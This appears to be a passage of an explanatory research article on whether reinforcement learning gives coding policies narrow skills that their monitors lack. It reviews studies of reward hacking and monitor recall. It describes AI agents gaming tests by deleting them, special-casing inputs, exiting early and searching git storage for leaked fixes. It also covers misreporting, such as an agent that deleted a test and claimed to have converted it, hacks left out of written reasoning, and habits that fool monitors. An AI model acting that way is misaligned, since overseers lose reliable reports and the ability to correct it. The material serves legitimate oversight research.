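# When reinforcement learning gives a model narrow skills that its monitor lacks

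## What are a policy, a monitor and a capability gap?

Companies train large language models in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training then makes it useful. An important part of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, some process scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. A policy can learn unintended ways of scoring well, so developers often have a second system, called the monitor, read its work and flag bad behaviour.

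Many monitors are general-purpose language models, so RL on a task such as programming can make the policy much better at that task while the monitor stays the same. The monitor may then be weakest at the work it has to check. Whether this happens, and how much it matters, depend on how the policy is trained and monitored.

### Reinforcement learning on one coding task

RL needs a score for every attempt, and human grading is too slow to keep up. The usual solution is to have an automatic check supply the score, as Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) discuss in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. For a mathematics problem, the check can compare the model's answer with the known one. For code, it is usually a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the new code and test whether it behaves correctly.

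*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers build a typical coding task. They take a public software project, pick a bug that its maintainers have since fixed, and restore the files to their state before the fix. The policy receives these files and a description of the bug. It works as an agent, so it can read and edit files, run commands, see the results and continue until it stops. Hidden tests then run on the edited files. These tests fail on the old code and pass on the maintainers' fix. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if the policy's code passes and 0 otherwise.

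A single score is hard to learn from, because a pass on an easy task and a pass on a very hard one both earn 1. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RL method, has the policy attempt the same task many times and compares the attempts with each other. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled 16 attempts per question, and so did the developers of the more recent models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Each attempt *i* gets an advantage, computed from its own reward and the rewards of the whole group of *G* attempts:

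$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. *COPO* (2025), a paper on a variant of GRPO, describes the GRPO update as raising the probability of attempts that score above the group's average and lowering the probability of those that score below it.

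An older method, proximal policy optimization, needed a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which replaces that model with the group's average reward and saves a good deal of memory and computing.

If all 16 attempts pass, or all 16 fail, no attempt beats the average and the policy learns nothing from the task. The MiMo-V2.6 developers filter out such groups, so the policy trains on tasks that it solves only some of the time. When the only reward comes at the end, basic GRPO gives every word in an attempt the same advantage, so it cannot credit a good diagnosis and discount a dubious step that came after it. The policy becomes more likely to repeat everything it did in a passing attempt, including the dubious step.

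These runs are large and can focus mostly on one kind of work. Each update for MiMo-V2.6 used 1,568 tasks and about 25,000 attempts, and coding made up 68% of the task mix. Over the run, the larger of the two models improved its score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, from 58.4 to 72.6.

### Reward hacking

Developers want a correct repair, and tests only approximate that goal. Gui defines reward hacking as a policy earning high reward without completing the intended task.

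The problem is older than today's language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

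A coding agent has more ways to do this than a boat does. It can change or delete the tests, write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or end the program early with a signal that means success. It can also look for the answer. *MiMo-V2.6* documents a case in which the policy was given a bug to fix in a software package, installed a newer release of the package and searched its source code for the maintainers' fix. An attempt that copies a fix this way passes the tests, and under GRPO it earns the same +1.73 as an honest repair.

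Models vary in how often they cheat, and some may be cheating less than before. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Gui tested mostly Chinese models, along with Claude Opus 4.8, and saw nearly all of them look for leaked answers on hard problems.

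### What a monitor is and what it does

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on tasks with known loopholes and tested the two main kinds of monitor on it, an LLM judge and a probe. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to read and rate the policy's work. The judge in this study was Qwen3 235B, nearly sixty times the size of the policy, and it gave ratings from 0 to 10. Its instructions described the task and explained reward hacking in general terms, but didn't mention the loophole. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the policy's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. It learns from labelled examples which patterns go with reward hacking, and gives a score between 0 and 1.

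A judge has to understand the code it reads, whereas a probe has no programming knowledge of its own and draws on whatever the policy's network already represents. If the policy becomes more skilled than its judge, the probe therefore probably does not fall behind in the same way. The probe's weakness is that the examples it was trained on may not resemble what the policy ends up doing.

Monitors also differ in what they can read. They may see the policy's actions (such as the commands it ran), its final output, or the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that read the written reasoning did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. Larger and more capable models also generally made better monitors. Access to the reasoning can partly make up for a monitor's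 lack of skill. If the policy writes that it will skip the real fix and special-case the tests, the monitor hardly needs to follow the code.

That help can shrink when training puts pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a Google safety document on a small training run of this kind, in which the share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

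Developers use monitors both during and after training. Once a model is in use, a monitor can flag suspect sessions for a person to review. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example of what it might look for. An agent assigned to update a set of tests deleted one that was failing, then said it had converted the tests.

During training, the monitor's verdict changes what the policy learns. Developers can penalize a flagged attempt or drop it from the update. For coding tasks in MiMo-V2.6, a grader set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero before the group's average was calculated. In the example of 16 attempts above, one of the four passes might be a hack. If the grader catches it, three passes remain, and by the same formula each honest pass rises to about +2.08 while the hack drops to −0.48. If the grader misses it, the hack keeps its +1.73 and the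 policy becomes more likely to try the same thing on the next task, whereas a miss in deployment need not make further hacks more likely.

When a monitor sets rewards, the policy also learns to satisfy the monitor. DeepSeek-AI kept learned reward models out of the reasoning training in *DeepSeek-R1* partly because it had found that such models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs.

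### Recall and false positives

It takes at least two numbers to describe how well a monitor works. Suppose a monitor reviews 1,000 attempts, of which 100 are reward hacks and 900 are honest. It flags 80 of the hacks and 45 of the honest attempts. Its recall, the share of hacks that it flags, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of honest attempts that it flags, is 45 out of 900, or 5%.

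Recall and the false-positive rate rise and fall together. A judge's rating becomes a yes-or-no flag once someone picks a threshold, and a lower threshold catches more hacks but also flags more honest attempts. A recall figure therefore means little without the false-positive rate. Wong and colleagues chose thresholds that gave a 5% false-positive rate on a separate set of examples. When hacks are rare, even that rate can make most flags wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 attempts are hacks, the same monitor flags 16 of them and 49 honest attempts, so about three in four flags are wrong.

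Measuring recall also requires knowing which attempts were hacks. A program can check this in an experiment with one known loophole, but nobody has a full list of the hacks in a production run. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, but that figure excludes any hacks the grader failed to recognise.

A monitor's recall can also differ widely between kinds of hack, which a single figure doesn't show. Suppose that 80 of the 100 hacks delete tests and the other 20 hide a shortcut deep in the program's logic. A monitor that catches 78 of the deletions and 2 of the hidden shortcuts has a recall of 80% overall but only 10% on the hidden shortcuts.

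### The capability gap, in four claims

A model's scores, listed skill by skill, make up its capability profile. A local capability gap is the policy's lead over the monitor in one particular skill. If the policy solves 70 of 100 hard debugging tasks and the monitor solves 45, the gap in debugging is 25 points, and it can exist even when the two models have about the same overall score. The worry that such gaps undermine monitoring rests on a chain of four claims:

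1. RL raises some of the policy's skills much more than others.
2. The monitor does not gain those skills.
3. Catching the policy's bad behaviour depends on those skills.
4. Overall scores hide the difference, so a developer who picks a monitor by them does not see the problem.

Uneven gains are plausible when two-thirds of a model's training is coding, but Tu and colleagues found that several widely cited gains from reinforcement learning shrink or disappear when the models being compared get the same number of tries.

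Whether the monitor lacks the new skills depends on which model the developers use as the monitor. In MiMo-V2.6, the grader for general office-type tasks was a version of the model from the supervised stage before RL, so the policy could improve while its grader stayed the same. The grader for most of the coding tasks also came from supervised training, but besides reading code it could run its own tests and compare successful and failed attempts at the same task.

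The least certain link is that detection depends on skill. Almost anyone can spot a deleted test, but some cheating is harder to recognise. Gui counts it as honest work when an agent browses a project's full history with a routine command in git, the tool that records successive versions of the files. Gui counts it as cheating when the agent searches git's raw storage for a later fix that no longer appears in the history, and notes that reaching this material takes specialised knowledge. A monitor without that knowledge could easily confuse the two, and so miss the cheating or flag the honest work. Audits in *MiMo-V2.6* also found that policies trained without the coding grader increasingly wrote code that suppressed errors or relaxed validation checks to pass the tests. It takes some experience to tell such workarounds from ordinary defensive programming.

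The claim about overall scores differs from the other three because the gap exists even if that claim is false. In that case, developers can see the gap and choose another monitor.

A monitor can also miss a hack that it has the skill to detect. Suppose the policy has learned to add a confident comment saying that all tests pass, and the monitor approves the code because of it. We can test this by removing the comment and showing the monitor the same code again. If it now flags the hack, it already had the skill, and the policy had learned a habit that happens to get past this particular monitor. A monitor that was better at programming would catch more buried shortcuts, but the comment might still mislead it.

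## How uneven does reinforcement learning make a model's skills?

The first claim in the chain is that RL raises some of the policy's skills much more than others. The policy may get much better at the skill it practises while improving little at others, or even getting worse at them. Either way, its lead over an unchanged monitor is largest in the practised skill. Losses in other skills also pull down the policy's overall score, which can make it look no better than the monitor.

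Researchers disagree about how far the gains from reinforcement learning spread, and much of the disagreement comes from what they count as a different skill. Most of their results are consistent with gains spreading to tasks that resemble the training tasks.

### Why training concentrates on code and mathematics

When each update takes thousands of attempts, tasks that a program can check are by far the easiest to use. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. A short Python program checks each proposed counterexample in about an eighth of a second. One of the researchers checked 177 of these verdicts by hand and agreed with 97.7% of them. Each reinforcement learning run took about nine hours on a single consumer graphics card.

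Programs can also write the problems. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 kinds of puzzle and exercise, each with code that generates new problems and checks the answers. Researchers can generate as many problems as they need and set the difficulty so that the policy solves some and fails others, as GRPO requires.

In other fields, programs can check fewer tasks. A program can mark a medical exam question that has one right answer, but developers need people or a language model to judge a legal brief or a business plan, and a language model can make a new mistake each time it judges. Companies still train models on some of these tasks, including the office-type tasks in MiMo-V2.6, but the difficulty of checking them probably helps explain why most of that run was coding.

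### Evidence that gains stay narrow

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *Breaking Barriers*. From Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, they chose 18 RL-trained models whose developers had disclosed the training data. They tested each model, and the model it started from, on 16 benchmarks. Four covered mathematics, seven covered coding, and five covered medicine, law, finance and checking statements against tables, which the researchers group together as knowledge-intensive reasoning.

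On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points outside them. For 13 of the 18 models, the change was more favourable inside the trained domains than outside.

The average gain in trained domains comes entirely from two versions of one coding model, Absolute Zero Reasoner. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their trained domains. The average change for the other 16 models, excluding the two Absolute Zero Reasoner versions, is about −0.2 points inside the trained domains and −3.7 outside. This gap comes mostly from losses outside the trained domains rather than large gains inside them.

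The 7-billion-parameter version of Absolute Zero Reasoner is also the study's most extreme case. It gained 30.12 points in coding and lost 23.31 points outside coding (an appendix gives the loss as 38.80). The scores on individual benchmarks cast doubt on both numbers. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the starting model scored 0.5% and the trained one 76.8%. A smaller starting model from the same family scored 67.3% on them, so the larger one probably could program but failed to present its answers in the expected form. Much of the coding gain may come from fixing that formatting problem.

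Outside coding, the trained model improved greatly on grade-school mathematics, from 11.4% to 80.1%, and on checking statements against tables, from 22.8% to 76.1%. Its only large fall was on LegalBench, a set of legal questions, from 61.7% to 17.5%. Hu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of questions, and LegalBench evidently has enough of them to lower the overall score despite these gains. Of the other two sizes of the same model, the 3-billion-parameter version lost 6 points in coding and gained almost 3 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 points in coding and 24 elsewhere. These inconsistent results are poor evidence for how narrow RL makes a model in general.

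Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on coding, and lost 0.27 on the knowledge-intensive benchmarks. Models trained only on code improved more in mathematics than in coding. Hu and colleagues suggest that the two fields call for similar reasoning. To test this, they had one language model solve sample tasks and another label each reasoning step as planning, calculating, verifying and so on. They measured how much the mix of steps differed between fields, on a scale where 0 means identical. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and code, and 0.69 between code and the knowledge-intensive tasks.

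These 18 models differ in many ways besides their training domain, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They used GRPO to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter model in three separate runs, each on 40,000 problems from one domain: mathematics, code or general knowledge. The mathematics and code runs each improved the model in their own domain and made it significantly worse outside it. The knowledge run made the model worse at knowledge-intensive tasks, its own domain, but better at mathematics.

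The effects were uneven even within coding. After the code run, the model's score on BigCodeBench, which tests the use of many software libraries, rose from 11.2% to 25.3%. Its score on HumanEval, which requires writing short self-contained functions, fell from 65.2% to 53.0%. A policy could therefore have a large lead over its monitor in one kind of programming and none in another.

Longer training widened the gap between mathematics and other skills. Hu and colleagues followed a training run on mathematics and tested the model every 100 steps. After 100 steps it had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 elsewhere, and after 1,200 steps it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5. If developers had kept the starting model as the monitor, it would by then have been weaker than the trained model in mathematics but stronger elsewhere.

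### Mathematics training and its effect on coding

A larger model might be expected to generalise better. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Within mathematics, improvement followed a regular curve:

$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N)$$

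Here *L* is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, *C* is the amount of computing used in training, and *N* is the model's size. *E* sets the starting level and *k* is the speed of learning. Larger models had a higher *k*, although the advantage levelled off beyond about 32 billion parameters. The models also improved on mathematics benchmarks they had not trained on, from school exercises to competition problems.

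Outside mathematics, scores on HumanEval and on a set of graduate-level science questions barely changed, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Larger models learned the practised skill faster, but their gains did not spread further. The tests outside mathematics were small, with 200 logic puzzles and 164 coding problems, so they could have missed modest effects.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found that reinforcement learning on other tasks can make a model worse at coding. They used two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a "base" version that had only been through pretraining and an "instruct" version that had also had supervised training in following instructions. They trained each version on DeepScaleR (a general collection of mathematics problems), on Countdown (a game of combining given numbers to reach a target), and on the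 two together. The table gives the coding scores, in percent.

| Starting model | RL training data | HumanEval | MBPP | Coding average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 70.1 | 64.8 | 67.5 |
| Base | DeepScaleR | 82.0 | 39.2 | 60.6 |
| Base | Countdown | 23.8 | 35.4 | 29.6 |
| Base | both | 66.5 | 62.0 | 64.2 |
| Instruct | none | 82.9 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| Instruct | DeepScaleR | 78.1 | 53.6 | 65.8 |
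| Instruct | Countdown | 79.9 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| Instruct | both | 80.5 | 54.4 | 67.4 |

The coding average fell in all six runs. It fell most after the narrowest training, on Countdown alone, which raised the base model's Countdown score from about 1% to 77%.

It is less clear that the models lost programming skill. After training on DeepScaleR, the base model gained 12 points on HumanEval and lost 26 on MBPP, though both benchmarks ask for short Python programs. The format of the questions is a likely cause. Li and colleagues tested a model they had trained on logic puzzles, changing only the template, the fixed text placed around each question. The model scored 3.0% on MBPP with one template and 64.4% with another. A lower benchmark score can thus reflect a lost skill or just a mismatch in format. The difference matters for monitoring because a policy that scores poorly due to format is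 more capable than its score indicates.

### Evidence that gains spread

In several studies, however, reinforcement learning on one kind of task also improved performance on others. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one category of tasks from their library at a time and tested it on other categories. Scores rose in 13 of the 16 pairings and fell by at most 2.3 points in the other three. Training on algorithmic tasks, such as search and step-by-step procedures, raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%.

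All of these tasks come from one library, which has programs to generate and check them. The training gave a small extra reward for correct formatting, so some of the gain in a category where the model began near zero may come from better formatting. The gains were also uneven on established tests. Training on the library's mathematics tasks raised this model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by 9.7 points, but a Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1.

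*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) reports a result that is harder to explain away. Zhu and Kang also worked on *Breaking Barriers*. This time, the three researchers trained a newer 4-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing SQL database queries, then tested each trained model on the other three domains. The trained model did better than the starting model in nine of the 12 pairs of training and test domains.

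Their numbers are deliberately cautious. Instead of the measured accuracy, they report a floor that the true accuracy exceeds with high probability. For a new domain, the floor follows from:

$$\text{true accuracy} \;\ge\; \text{measured accuracy} - \left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here *m* is the number of test questions, *n* is the number of answers the model gives to each, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the floor is wrong. With 4,096 questions, 64 answers each and a 5% chance of error, the subtraction is about 2.4 points, and the nine improvements remain after it.

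Mathematics was the best training domain. Training on it helped in all three other domains, and the resulting model's floor on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the starting model's accuracy. That contradicts the earlier finding that mathematics does not help with knowledge-intensive tasks. The worst result was a loss of 4.0 points in mathematics after SQL training. Training in the other domains helped little with SQL, and no model trained in them had a floor above 13% on SQL.

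Two features of the experiment may have helped skills transfer between domains. The mathematics and general-knowledge tasks both required the model to put its final answer in a marked box, so a model that learned this habit in one domain would score better in the other. The researchers also compressed what each model had learned into an update of just 3,984 adjustable numbers, which may be less likely to disturb other skills.

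Zouak and colleagues looked for narrowing and found none. Their model improved in all six fields of mathematics they tested. Even in real analysis, which made up only 6.7% of the RL training data, it solved six of the 13 test problems, up from three. The model also improved on mathematics benchmarks it had not trained on. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 65%, but the researchers attribute part of this gain to formatting. GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, is the better test because the starting model already formatted its answers correctly. The GSM8K score rose from 83% to 88%, while supervised training alone produced no gain.

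These tests are all in mathematics, which Hu and colleagues would count as a single domain. The result is therefore consistent with gains that don't extend beyond mathematics.

### What might reconcile the studies

Similarity between tasks best explains where gains spread. They usually spread among fields of mathematics and among short logical puzzles, and less often to law or medicine. But similarity does not explain why mathematics training helped coding in *Breaking Barriers*, did almost nothing for it in the scaling study and hurt it in the experiments of Li and colleagues. These studies used different models, training problems and answer formats, and nobody has varied these one at a time across all three fields.

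The starting model matters. When Li and colleagues trained on code, the instruct version improved on four of five tests outside coding, while the base version got worse on four of five. They looked at the base version's answers and found that code training had made its output rigid, so the scoring program often could not extract an answer. Developers of current models normally do supervised training before RL, so the instruct result is the better guide to practice.

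So far, model size has shown no consistent effect on how evenly gains spread across skills. Among the models that Hu and colleagues tested, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepCoder gained about 4 points both inside and outside coding, while the 14-billion-parameter version lost points in both. The evidence for broad gains comes from models of 3 or 4 billion parameters, and Tan and colleagues saw narrow gains in models of up to 72 billion.

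Mixing domains in training helps, at least for the domains in the mix. When Li and colleagues trained the base model on mathematics and puzzles together, its coding average dropped from 67.5% to 44.9%. Adding code to the mix prevented that drop and gave the best overall average of any combination, 56.6%. However, the model scored only 49.7% on puzzles, compared with 62.0% after training on puzzles alone. Mixing helped less in a smaller experiment in *Breaking Barriers*, where a model trained on equal parts of mathematics, code and general knowledge gained 1.9 points in coding but got worse in the other two domains.

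The choice of reward can also affect a model's other skills. Zouak and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point. One received credit only for a successful counterexample, and the other also received partial credit. Their success rates on the trained task were about the same, so testing only that task would not have revealed a difference. But when shown true theorems, the first model recognised 66% of them as true and the second only 33%.

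### Agentic training and frontier models

Most of these experiments used single questions with short answers, whereas a coding agent works through many steps and has to recover from its mistakes. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), a study of training coding agents for varied work, found that different tasks use nearly the same commands for finding and searching files. An agent that gets better at exploring one software project should therefore get better at exploring others, even when the task changes.

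*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) provides a more direct test. The researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding model far larger than the small models above, with RL alone on 1,700 tasks written by experts. They then tested it on six coding benchmarks from outside the training set, including one with software builds that take hours. The trained model worked more efficiently on two of the benchmarks. On DeepSWE, its median number of steps fell by about a third, to 98, and on Terminal-Bench 3 it fell by about a quarter, to 78.

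The researchers also read pairs of attempts at tasks that only the trained model had solved. The starting model tended to lose track of requirements, test too little, break working features, or finish without a reliable way to tell whether its result was right. The trained model implemented the whole specification and based its tests on the requirements instead of on its own code. These habits are useful in almost any programming task. Because the pairs came only from new successes, they can't show what the model may have become worse at. The evidence is also limited to coding, the subject of all six benchmarks.

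A proper test of agents would train them in one environment and measure the effect in very different ones, such as a web shop or a household simulation. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trains agents in one environment at a time and tests them in the others. The researchers chose this design because few agentic environments are public, which also helps explain why there is so little evidence of this kind.

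It is uncertain how much of this applies to frontier models. Their developers train them on many domains at once, after extensive supervised training, and both practices should protect against the sharp losses seen in some small models. Frontier models are also much larger than the ones in most of these studies. Zhu and colleagues note that many deployed models are orders of magnitude larger than their 4-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which only part of the network is active for each word.

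Other differences could make frontier models more uneven. In the long mathematics run, the gap between trained and untrained domains stopped growing after the model had seen the whole training set once. A company that keeps adding new coding tasks might not reach that plateau. A training mixture can also include only tasks that someone can score, so the skills hardest to check may still fall behind.

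The evidence therefore supports a moderate form of the first claim. RL on code probably raises coding skill more than skill in unrelated fields, and some of the gain carries over to mathematics and other work with a similar structure. The evidence does not show that a frontier model must get worse at everything else. The policy's lead also seems to depend heavily on the monitor's own training. A monitor trained with RL on other coding tasks may share many of the policy's new skills, while a monitor from before the RL stage would lack them.

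## Does a model that learns to solve a task also learn to check it?

To give a monitor the policy's new skills, developers can copy the trained policy and instruct the copy to review the original's work, or they can put a separate monitor through the same reinforcement learning. Either monitor will have practised solving the tasks rather than checking solutions, so it will close the capability gap only if skill at solving carries over to checking.

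### When checking is easier than solving

Most people expect checking a solution to be easier than finding one, as it is in sudoku. Filling in a grid can take a long search, but checking a finished grid takes only 27 quick tests, because each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks must contain every digit from 1 to 9. The checker doesn't need to know any techniques for solving sudoku.

Other tasks have no such shortcut. Checking a long multiplication usually means redoing it, and checking the answer to a specialised chemistry question takes much the same knowledge as answering it.

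Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the difference with 37 language models and nine sets of tasks. One model answered the questions and another judged each answer right or wrong. The researchers then calculated how much the judging helped:

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are right} - \text{share of all answers that are right}$$

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the checker accepts 54 of the 60 right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 66 accepted answers are right, or about 82%, which is a gain of 22 points over the original 60%. Gains were larger for sudoku, logic problems and school mathematics than for questions that depend on knowledge of science or society.

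A long change to a code base is harder to check than a sudoku grid. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that coding agents are reversing the usual relation, so that producing a sophisticated solution is now easier than reliably checking it. One reason is that a request for a code change rarely states everything its author wants, whereas the rules of sudoku are complete.

The reviewer may also have to read far more than the change itself. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which a language model judged 200 code changes, half of them correct, without running them. Although it could compare each change with a known correct fix and the relevant tests, it was right only 80 to 87% of the time when it had to answer in a single step, without exploring the rest of the project. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), an analysis of 330,000 proposed changes to software projects,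 found that human reviewers paid less attention as changes grew. Very large and very small changes more often contained bugs that the reviewers had missed.

Current models approve many faulty code changes. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review 90 changes that coding agents made to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers could read the whole project and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings. Across all reviews, the models approved the wrong changes 59% of the time. The best combination, Opus at high effort, still approved 45% of them. Reviewers rejected correct changes about 9% of the time.

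These figures may make the reviewers look worse than they are. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. The changes were also unusually hard to judge, since the benchmark's tests had already filtered out the obvious failures. A monitor in RL faces a similar selection, because the most important attempts for it to judge are the ones that passed.

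Models do much better on small, self-contained pieces of code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test by Mahmud in which 12 current models reviewed single modules of hardware design. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. But some achieved this by being very strict, and the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

### Training the same model to solve or to check

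In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether learning to solve problems improves a model's ability to check solutions. They trained each of three Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) in two separate ways, both using GRPO for 1,000 steps on the same set of mathematics problems.

In one run, the model earned a reward for reaching the right answer, as in ordinary RL. In the other, it wrote solutions, and a program compared them with the known answers. The model then read a problem and one of its own solutions, and earned a reward for correctly judging whether that solution was right. It earned nothing for solving the problem. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so the model could not do well by always giving the same verdict.

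The researchers then had the models judge solutions from a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

After training to solve tasks, the smallest of the three models was worse than chance at checking, and the mid-sized one was worse at it than before. Training to check improved all three. Chen and colleagues conclude that better solving does not bring a matching improvement in checking.

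The result for the 7-billion-parameter model weakens that conclusion. Training to solve raised its accuracy as a judge by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training to check. It is also the closest in size to the policies that companies train, though still far smaller. With only three models, we can't tell whether larger models generally gain more checking skill from training to solve or whether this one is an exception.

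The smallest model may also be a weak test, because training to solve problems taught it little that could carry over to checking. Training raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark only from 52.2% to 54.2%, based on its most common answer to each problem.

A second experiment also supports this conclusion. The researchers took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes in them, and asked models to continue them. To succeed, a model had to notice the mistake and recover. Models trained to check did much better than untrained ones, while models trained to solve did only slightly better.

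The effect in the opposite direction was stronger. Models trained only to check became about as good at solving as models trained to solve. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the smallest model averaged 21.7% after training to check and 20.2% after training to solve. The middle one averaged 29.5% and 28.5%, and the largest 38.4% and 38.9%. After training to check, the largest model also wrote solutions about a quarter as long. Chen and colleagues think it had learned to recognise when its work was probably wrong, and so did less pointless rechecking. Training to check did not match training to solve everywhere. On the 2025 AIME competition problems, the largest model scored 11.7% after training to check and 18.1% after training to solve.

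This effect is easy to understand in mathematics, where judging a solution often means working through the problem again, so a model that practises checking also gets some practice at solving. Practice at solving does not necessarily teach checking, because a model can earn its reward for a right answer without ever examining a wrong one. In coding, practice at checking may not help as much, because writing a large program involves much work that a reviewer never has to do.

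### Evidence from coding and tool use

Some models trained with RL on code are also good judges of code. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2025) tested 26 models on tasks such as choosing which of two programs is correct without running either. The models that reason at length before answering did best, including DeepCoder, whose training focused on coding, and AceReason-Nemotron, whose training focused on coding and mathematics. Qwen3-8B beat some models of up to 70 billion parameters trained specifically as judges, though several of those judges came from an older generation of models.

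So training a model to solve a task probably can help it check solutions. But the leading models in this test all reason at length, and that may matter more than their practice at coding. Choosing between two programs is also easier than a monitor's usual job. Jiang and colleagues found that models judged programs less well when they scored them one at a time.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) shows that models can solve problems about equally well but differ widely in how well they check their answers. The researchers trained copies of one 4-billion-parameter model with different kinds of RL, then asked each copy to judge its own answers. On one set of coding problems, the copy trained to use software tools solved 63.0%, and the copy trained on five domains at once solved 63.2%. When they judged their own coding answers with the full reasoning in view, the tool-trained copy scored 99.4 and the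 five-domain copy scored 76.1. The copy trained on coding alone solved 65.0% of the problems and scored 94.2 as a judge, slightly below the 95.7 the model scored before RL.

The researchers suggest that tool use teaches a model to check its work because it has to respond to the result of each action. If so, training could also help monitors made from coding agents, which see what their commands do. However, the evidence comes from one training run on a small model, and the tools were for office work rather than programming.

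Across all the copies, better solvers judged answers more accurately when they saw only the final answer (correlation 0.63) and less accurately when they saw the full reasoning (−0.53). These correlations are hard to interpret because each copy judged different answers. A judge that approves everything scores higher when the solver is right more often, so part of the positive correlation may not reflect skill at checking.

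### How RL can make a checker more lenient

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, trained tiny models (1 to 16 million parameters) on multiplication and sudoku. The models worked step by step, marking each step as right or wrong and trying again after marking one wrong. Supervised training taught them both to solve and to check. The researchers then trained them with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rewarding only correct final answers. In multiplication, the models became more accurate on problems like those in training. They also rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues call this an optimistic bias.

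Their mathematics helps explain it. In a simplified version of the task, the expected number of steps a model must propose to reach a correct answer is:

$$\bar{T} = \frac{n}{\mu(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)e_+}$$

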